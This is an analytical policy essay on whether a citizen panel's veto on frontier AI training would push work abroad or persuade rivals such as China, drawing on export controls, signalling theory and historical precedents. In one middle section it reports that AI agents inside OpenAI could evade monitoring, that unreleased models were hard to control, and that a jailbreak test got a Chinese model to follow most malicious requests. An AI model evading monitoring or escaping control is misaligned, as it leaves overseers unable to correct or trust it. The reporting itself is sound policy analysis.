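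Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

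Critics of the controls point to how quickly China has adapted. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that those who wrote the first rules underestimated how far developers could get by using larger numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from a Chinese factory, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller is more advanced). Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

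Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, so some of the growth would have come anyway. A three-month model gap also doesn't prove the controls failed, because the gap might have closed without them.

Both readings can be true. The controls seem to have cut the number of chips China has and given Beijing a reason to depend less on foreign chips, which would explain why Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Both effects matter to a panel. Fewer chips would slow Chinese developers if American developers stopped. But in Gan's agreement example, a follower that relied less on copying caught up with a halted leader sooner, so years of controls could make a later pause harder to sustain.

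### What a veto would set free

Export controls are meant to keep chips from a rival. On its own, a veto on training would do nearly the opposite, because it would free up some of American companies' chips, staff and customers for rivals.

China's own factories could quickly replace only a little of the stopped work. Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's, so even if Huawei doubled production and put all the extra chips into frontier training, it would add only another 4% of Nvidia's output. American chips are a much larger potential source. If exporters sent China one quarter's worth of the Google chips that Broadcom ships, they would roughly double China's stock as of the end of 2025. Activity leakage from an American veto would therefore depend more on American export policy than on Chinese industry.

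Existing law leaves several ways for blocked work to move abroad. The November rule covers chips that go abroad, but a veto would idle chips already in American data centres. It is less clear whether a foreign company may rent those chips, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes a bill in Congress that would bring some such rentals under export law. The November rule also formally repealed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. That classification would have given the government a direct way to stop a blocked company from moving an unfinished model overseas. The chip rules also do not stop engineers from taking jobs abroad.

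Customers would be the quickest to move to rival developers. Parekh notes that Chinese models led usage this year on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models. If a panel blocked only the release of new American models, many of these developers could change supplier without rebuilding their products.

Washington took four years after its first controls to restrict chip rentals. If a veto left a gap that large for that long, Chinese developers would have several times the six to twelve months they are expected to need. To prevent this, the government would have to ban rentals to rivals, control exports of model weights and decide what happens to idle chips before the veto began.

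A veto could be unsafe even if activity leakage were low, because the danger depends on how capable the most advanced systems are. A Chinese developer could reach a dangerous level of capability with a small fraction of the chips that American companies had stopped using.

### If Britain or France stopped

A veto in a smaller country would remove less danger and would probably lead to less new danger abroad.

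Britain's main frontier developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by the American company Alphabet. If a British panel blocked a training run, Google could give the work to its staff in California, and most of its data centres are already outside Britain. Close to 100% of the work could move, but the same company would do it under the same safety rules, so it would be about as dangerous as before. Risk leakage would then be close to 1, and the veto would achieve almost nothing, though it would also do little harm. Google might lose a few researchers who refused to move. Britain might lose some of the cooperation that lets its AI Security Institute test leading American models.

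France has its own developer in Mistral, a Paris company that publishes many of its models' weights. A French law could bind Mistral wherever it trained its models, which a British law could hardly do to Google. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads every open model, however, so Mistral isn't at the frontier, and the leading American and Chinese developers have little to learn from it. If a French veto stopped Mistral's work, its customers could download a Chinese or American model the same day, and its researchers could go back to the large American companies, where its three founders worked before starting it. The veto would remove a small hazard and have little effect abroad.

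Some smaller countries have more power over chip supply than over AI itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands or South Korea could affect frontier AI more by changing its export rules than by stopping all AI training on its own territory.

### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

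Opponents of a veto usually assume that they are, which would put the relative danger *k* well above 1.

China has more binding national rules on AI models than the United States, though they mainly address dangers other than loss of human control. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Much of the testing concerns political and other illegal content. The measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover the internal use that worries many researchers. A voluntary government framework from September 2025 does list loss of human control among the risks.

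On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover training and internal use, but their effect would depend largely on whether they were compulsory. The American government relies on the voluntary accord of September 2026. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

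The leading American companies appear more careful than their Chinese rivals, judging by published safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and put the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in the D range. It also put the American companies xAI and Meta in the D range, so nationality explains only part of the difference. The grades reflect what companies disclose, which may not match what they do. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but have published much less about how they carry them out.

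Tests of the models support the same conclusion. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common method of getting round safeguards on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre is part of a government competing with China, and developers in both countries have released many models since. The test measured how easily people could misuse a model, which is weak evidence of whether its developer could keep control of a more powerful one.

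Chinese developers commonly publish their models' weights, which adds to the danger of misuse because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. Some American companies also publish weights, and Raschka places Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about three months behind Kimi.

American developers don't set a high standard themselves. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that AI agents working inside OpenAI had several ways to avoid the company's monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It now does so for its most capable models. These findings, together with Mills's report of unreleased models that have been hard to control, suggest that even the safest American companies are still some way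 from being safe.

### What Qiushi's warning shows

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

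The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders regard the danger as a Western invention. That matters for models like Fudenberg and Koh's, where a rival holds back only if it believes in the hazard. But it is evidence of what the Party is willing to print, not of what Moonshot or DeepSeek do in their laboratories. Gao Wen rejected a slowdown only weeks later.

Beijing's handling of the H200 provides evidence beyond its statements. It denied its own companies chips they wanted in order to pursue long-term independence. A government willing to do that could also slow its developers for safety, though so far its goal has been independence.

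### What nobody can compare

The most important evidence on *k* is missing for Chinese developers. Outsiders know about gaps in OpenAI's monitoring because the company let METR look, and about trouble with unreleased American models because employees talked to reporters. No comparable outside review of a leading Chinese developer's internal systems has appeared. This could be because Chinese developers have fewer problems, face fewer inspections or have less freedom to talk about either. Outsiders also don't know how strong the best unreleased Chinese models are, how well Chinese companies guard their weights, or how strictly officials would enforce a safety rule that slowed a national champion.

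A comparison would also have to hold capability constant. A weaker model may look safe because it can't do much, and a stronger one may look dangerous because its developer tested it more thoroughly. The published tests suggest that *k* was above 1 for misuse in 2025, but there is no basis for estimating it for loss of control. A panel could reasonably try values from about 1 to 5. At 1, a veto would leave the risk unchanged if all of the work moved abroad, and at 5, if a fifth of it did.

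Chinese developers have mostly built systems whose abilities and failures American companies had discovered months earlier, so even a complete record of Chinese developers' conduct would cover only how they behave as followers. If the Americans stopped, a Chinese developer would eventually have to train a model more capable than any that others had tested, and its earlier safety record would be little help in predicting how it would handle that.

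## Whether one country's restraint persuades others to follow

A veto would do much more good if it led rival governments to stop too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for holding back depends on this, since in their game restraint is the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race. A rival would have to believe that the country with the panel had stopped and wouldn't soon restart, and it would have to prefer joining the pause to overtaking that country.

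### Signals that a bluffer wouldn't send

A government that planned to keep building in secret would also announce a pause, so rivals learn little from the announcement. They learn more from a costly signal, which is an action that a sincere government would take but a bluffer would not, because the bluffer would lose more than it gained. If a bluffer stands to gain 10 by fooling its rival, it will give up 5 to do so, but not 12. A rival that sees a government give up 12 can therefore conclude that the government is sincere.

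In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by spending something at the outset that they can't get back, as when they mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war. He was studying threats to fight, whereas a veto is a promise to hold back.

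Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. A citizen veto could involve all four.

| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Example in a citizen veto |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Money wasted on a training run that the panel cancels |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of data centres that the veto leaves idle |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | The political price of overruling the panel |
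| Reducible | At once, but it recovers some if it keeps its promise | A deposit of chips or money that it loses if it restarts |

A legislature can end a veto's largest instalment cost, the sales and progress lost each month, by repealing the veto. Quek notes that a country may need to tie its hands to make a promise to pay such costs believable. A rival would therefore care more about how hard the veto was to repeal than about how much it had cost so far.

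In Quek's experiments, most kinds of signals were more credible than free ones only when their costs were high. The exception was reducible costs, which improved credibility even when they were low.

Stopping frontier AI work should be a better signal than wasting the same amount of money, because a government that thinks the work is dangerous loses less by giving it up than one that hopes to use it to dominate its rivals. The signal would also be stronger from some countries than others. An American veto would halt several of the world's leading developers, but if a British veto merely moved Google's training runs to California, the Chinese government would have no reason to think anyone had given anything up.

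### Reassuring a rival that fears domination

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An adversary that expected to lose its independence might start a war to keep it. The same fear could push foreign governments to develop AI more recklessly, so a country that reassured its rivals might also make their AI work less dangerous.

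Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean building powerful AI without abusing it. A veto is a different policy because it stops the building, but their model still helps judge which sacrifices would convince a rival.

In the model, one country is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The country sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. Each side loses *c* in a war. If the rival waits and the country uses its advantage to dominate, the rival loses *V*, which is greater than *c*. An aggressive country gains *D* by dominating, while a restrained one gains nothing.

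The rival does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of domination is above *c* / *V*. For example, if domination would be ten times as bad as a war, it does better by attacking if it thinks that chance is above 10%.

Sunk costs can't reassure a rival, because an aggressive country would pay more to appear restrained than a restrained country would pay to prove that it is. A restrained country would pay up to *c*, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive country would pay up to *c* + *D*, where *D* is what it gains by dominating. If *c* is 5 and *D* is 20, the limits are 5 and 25, so the aggressive country can match any payment a restrained one would make.

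Tying a country's hands can work, for example through a penalty it faces only if it uses its advantage. A penalty above 20 would stop even an aggressive country from doing so. Both kinds of country would accept the penalty to avoid a war, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to because neither would use the advantage.

Such a large penalty is hard to arrange. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and a dominant country could ignore foreign anger. A sum that looks large today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

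A veto makes the problem easier at first, because a country that has stopped building doesn't yet have the advantage. Breaking its promise only lets it resume a long and uncertain project, and a moderate political penalty might be enough to deter that. But if the country keeps buying chips during the pause, it can restart faster, and it becomes more tempted to break the promise.

Intentions can also change, especially when leaders do, and Patell and Guest think an adversary would worry about this. If a law required a panel's consent, the adversary would depend less on one president's character. It would still have to wonder about the next panel, since its members have not yet been drawn by lot.

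Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make promises harder to break, such as giving Congress more say over the use of force. A more speculative idea is to put many American chips in a country outside US control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The host could also help enforce a veto by cutting off access if developers resumed forbidden training. Patell and Guest accept that the US government is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

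A rival may not need complete reassurance, because it would also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. In the example above, measures that cut the perceived chance of domination from 12% to 8% would be enough to prevent a war.

### How a panel could strengthen a negotiator

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. Suppose a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

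A buyer's agent has a bargaining advantage if his board of directors has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months, because he can't raise his offer. Schelling thought American diplomats had a similar advantage when a law limited what they could concede and Congress wouldn't reconvene in time to change it. A citizen panel could give its government the same advantage by setting a minimum standard for an AI agreement and then disbanding.

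The other side must be able to see the constraint, and it may try to undo it. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the person holding the buyer's bet to release the buyer from it. A rival government could likewise appeal to the public from which the next panel would be drawn.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) developed this idea into a theory of two-level games, in which leaders negotiate with foreigners at one table and with legislators, interest groups and voters at another. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would win approval at home. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for instance, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

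Suppose two governments are negotiating how far both should cut frontier training. One has a citizen panel and wants a large cut, but would accept 30%. Its rival would accept at most 60%, so they could settle anywhere between those figures. If the panel will reject anything below 50%, its government can insist on at least that much, but if the panel demands 70%, there will be no deal because the rival won't go that high.

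Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that narrowing the set of deals a country can ratify can also rule out good ones, so the negotiator doesn't necessarily gain. When everyone involved would suffer without a deal, his model supports Schelling's view that the constraint helps the negotiator, except in extreme cases where negotiators are very impatient and compromise is difficult. AI negotiations would meet the condition of shared harm only if the rival also saw a continued race as harmful to itself.

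### How a panel could weaken one

Schelling's buyer keeps his money until the seller agrees, but a panel that has already stopped domestic AI work has given the rival country much of what it wanted without asking for anything in return. In the training example, the rival would accept a cut of up to 60% only because the other country would cut too. If that country has already stopped and won't restart, the rival has much less reason to cut anything.

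A panel that can reject a weak agreement can therefore strengthen its government's bargaining position, but it can weaken that position if it also has the power to stop the work and does so unconditionally. Such a panel would do better to set its minimum terms before blocking the work, or at least to make clear that the work could resume. After a stop, its government could still offer to extend the pause, share safety research or relax chip controls, though that last offer might speed up the developers it wanted to slow.

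A panel can also make its government's promises less reliable. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a leader breaks an agreement because people at home refuse to approve it. American negotiators once agreed in trade talks to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. A rival may also find it hard to tell whether a leader cannot keep a promise or is using domestic opposition as an excuse.

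Diplomats can count likely votes in a senate, but they can't question panel members who haven't been chosen yet. Polls would help if opinion was clearly on one side. If 60% of the public would support a deal after hearing the evidence, a randomly drawn panel of 100 would have about a 97% chance of approving it by majority. With 52% support, the chance would be about 62%. Polls taken before the hearings might also mislead, because the panel is supposed to consider evidence that most people haven't heard.

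Governments may also resist a panel's veto because leaders would want to be able to end a pause if a rival raced ahead. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on American commitments during and after the Cold War, Reiter (2025) argues that states usually avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. If Reiter is right, foreign officials will look for a way the government could get around any veto, and they will probably find one.

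### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He set no conditions. He later extended the decision to toxins, and by 1973 the country had destroyed its stocks.

The Biological Weapons Convention soon followed. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, and more than 180 countries have joined. Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones before the American decision, but the Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. The American decision probably helped, because the United States could hardly have promoted the treaty while keeping its own biological weapons.

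The Soviet Union, the main rival, signed the convention and then broke it by greatly expanding its secret programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

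Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme. The United States had dismissed staff and destroyed weapons, but Soviet officials couldn't confirm that the work hadn't continued somewhere else.

Nixon also had reasons for giving up these weapons that had little to do with setting an example. His advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and some feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The sacrifice was therefore modest, which made it a weak signal. Soviet cheating also did limited damage, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that stopped developing frontier AI might have no such substitute.

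It is unclear how much the American decision affected the Soviet programme. Moscow had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and advances in genetics gave it a new reason to expand the programme in the 1970s. It might have done so whatever Nixon decided.

The convention included no routine inspections, and governments failed to add them later. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that talks on verification collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. The United States had renounced these weapons without waiting for other countries, but it was unwilling to accept the proposed checks on its own compliance.

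### Nuclear testing before the 1963 treaty

The Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a large series, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries carried out the tests they had planned for that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, as treaty talks began in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later.

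The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went almost three years without a nuclear test, although no treaty required it. France had not promised to stop testing and exploded its first bomb in 1960. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed small underground tests within two weeks. But it had let its test programme run down while the Soviet Union prepared, and it couldn't begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

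President Kennedy tried restraint again in June 1963, saying the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries joined. France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

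Kennedy's promise may have helped, but other things also made agreement easier in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. Both superpowers had finished large series of tests. They could also keep testing underground, and each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to admit inspectors.

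A later attempt failed. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev paused all Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half. The United States never joined because it wanted to continue developing its weapons. American officials dismissed the pause as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before it.

The Soviet offers in 1958 and 1985 were worth less because of their timing. A country that has just completed its tests gives up little by pausing while it studies the results. An AI veto that began the day after developers finished training a new generation of models would invite suspicion for the same reason, especially if they kept using those models.

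### Switzerland's vote on genetically modified crops

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops and on farming GM animals. *Background on "spectacular victory" in Switzerland* (Koechlin and Ammann, 2005) reports that 55.7% voted in favour. Every canton had a majority in favour, including Basel, home to the agricultural company Syngenta, where the figure was 50.8%. The government and parliament had both recommended a no vote, according to Times Higher Education's *Switzerland votes in favour of five-year GM ban*.

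The Swiss vote for a moratorium on genetically modified organisms is the closest precedent for a national veto by ordinary citizens, although the whole electorate voted rather than a panel drawn by lot. The vote also bound politicians, because it put the moratorium in the constitution until November 2010. Parliament has since extended it several times, most recently in June 2025, to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. A foreign government would therefore have been wrong to assume that Swiss support for the moratorium would soon fade.

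The moratorium didn't stop research, field trials or imports of GM food and animal feed, but opponents still expected research to leave. GMWatch's *Development charities favour GM moratorium* (2005) reports that the economist Bernd Schips warned that companies would take their work abroad and estimated that around 40,000 jobs were at risk. He based that figure on surveys from before voters rejected much wider restrictions in 1998.

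There is little sign of an exodus on that scale. Syngenta kept its headquarters in Basel. In 2008 the government said the moratorium had caused no obvious problems for farmers, researchers or foreign relations, according to GMWatch's *GM crops banned in Switzerland until 2012*. The government had commissioned a national research programme on GM plants in the year of the vote. Vandals damaged one of the programme's wheat trials in 2008, forcing researchers to spend more on security.

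Nobody seems to have counted the projects or scientists that left, or the investments that companies decided against, so a smaller loss is possible. TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists* reports that the programme's leaders later urged Switzerland to continue field trials to keep its expertise. Companies were also reacting to conditions across Europe. Germany had held no popular vote like Switzerland's, but the German company BASF still moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, citing a lack of public acceptance in much of Europe.

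The Swiss moratorium on GM crops is weak evidence about whether a veto on AI training would push that work abroad. Swiss farmers weren't growing GM crops commercially before the vote, so there was no production to move, and companies could continue their research in Switzerland and sell the seeds elsewhere. The moratorium was also easy to keep because consumers had little interest in GM food and farmers could market their produce as GM-free. Developers and their customers would press much harder to end an AI veto.

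It is even harder to show that the vote persuaded other countries. Germany and France had recently voted to keep their national bans, according to GRAIN's *Swiss vote for 5 year GM moratorium* (2005), so they weren't following the Swiss. The EU had ended its moratorium the year before. In 2015 it gave members more freedom to ban GM crops, and more than half did, but voters in those countries had already opposed the crops for years. The largest growers, led by the United States and Brazil, kept planting GM crops, and the area planted worldwide roughly doubled between 2005 and 2019.

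Twenty years after the vote, Switzerland still has its moratorium, but it now seems to be adapting to its neighbours at least as much as they are to it. In 2026 the EU gave final approval to new rules for plants bred with newer genetic techniques, which DFG's *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026) welcomed as good for European competitiveness. The Swiss government has drafted a law for such plants that borrows the EU's criteria, though naturalsciences.ch notes that the law would require a risk assessment for all of them. The Swiss industry association scienceindustries wants looser rules and warns that the country risks falling behind.

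### Statements without legal force

Landemore expects public deliberation to influence governments more gradually. She thinks a public statement on AI could gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. She concedes that many signatories of the declaration violate it daily, but says a norm would at least give a coalition "something concrete to coordinate around".

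Nuclear testing supports her argument. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it haven't. Yet over the next 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out confirmed tests. The norm against testing isn't the only explanation, since the established nuclear powers already had data from hundreds of tests and could use computer simulations instead.

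A government can respect a norm in public and break it in private. After 1972 the Soviet Union denied having biological weapons while it built more of them. A government that could hide its chips might do the same under a norm against dangerous AI training, and outsiders would then know less about the danger than they did before the norm.

Norms also tend to form slowly. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two main treaties based on it took effect only in 1976. A Chinese developer might catch up with a halted American one within a year, so a public statement made today is unlikely to protect the first pause. It might still make a later agreement easier.

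A national panel would have less authority abroad than the global assembly Landemore proposes. Ryan, criticising Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, argues that people expected to follow rules should have some part in writing them. A Chinese official could raise the same objection to a standard written by a hundred Americans.

### How a rival might read a veto

China has no citizen panels with the power to stop a major industry, but its officials would understand domestic opposition. Putnam notes that approval at home needn't be democratic. In 1930, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. Chinese negotiators also have to satisfy Party leaders, ministries and the armed forces.

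Rival governments might still doubt that the panel was independent. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Officials who see companies that way may assume that Washington could quietly let them keep building. This would repeat the Soviet mistake about Nixon, which international inspectors might correct but a panel's sincerity would not.

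China has good reason to fear that the United States would reverse its policy. The United States has twice announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and in 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran that it had helped negotiate. If Congress could repeal a veto by a simple majority, China might treat the veto as temporary and keep building to be ready when American developers resumed. A fixed term and a high threshold for early repeal would make the veto more believable, but they would also make a mistake harder to correct.

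Convincing China that the veto was permanent could also backfire. Chinese leaders who saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma might interpret the commitment as weakness and press ahead, while leaders who saw it as a stag hunt would have reason to stop too.

Foreign restraint may help most when some officials in the rival government already want to slow down. Putnam found this pattern in the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. In both governments, a minority already favoured the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the international deal helped that minority get it adopted.

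An American veto could likewise help Chinese officials who share the fears published in *Qiushi*, because their opponents could no longer say that the Americans would never stop. But officials who oppose a slowdown, as Gao Wen does, could cite the same veto as a chance to overtake the United States.
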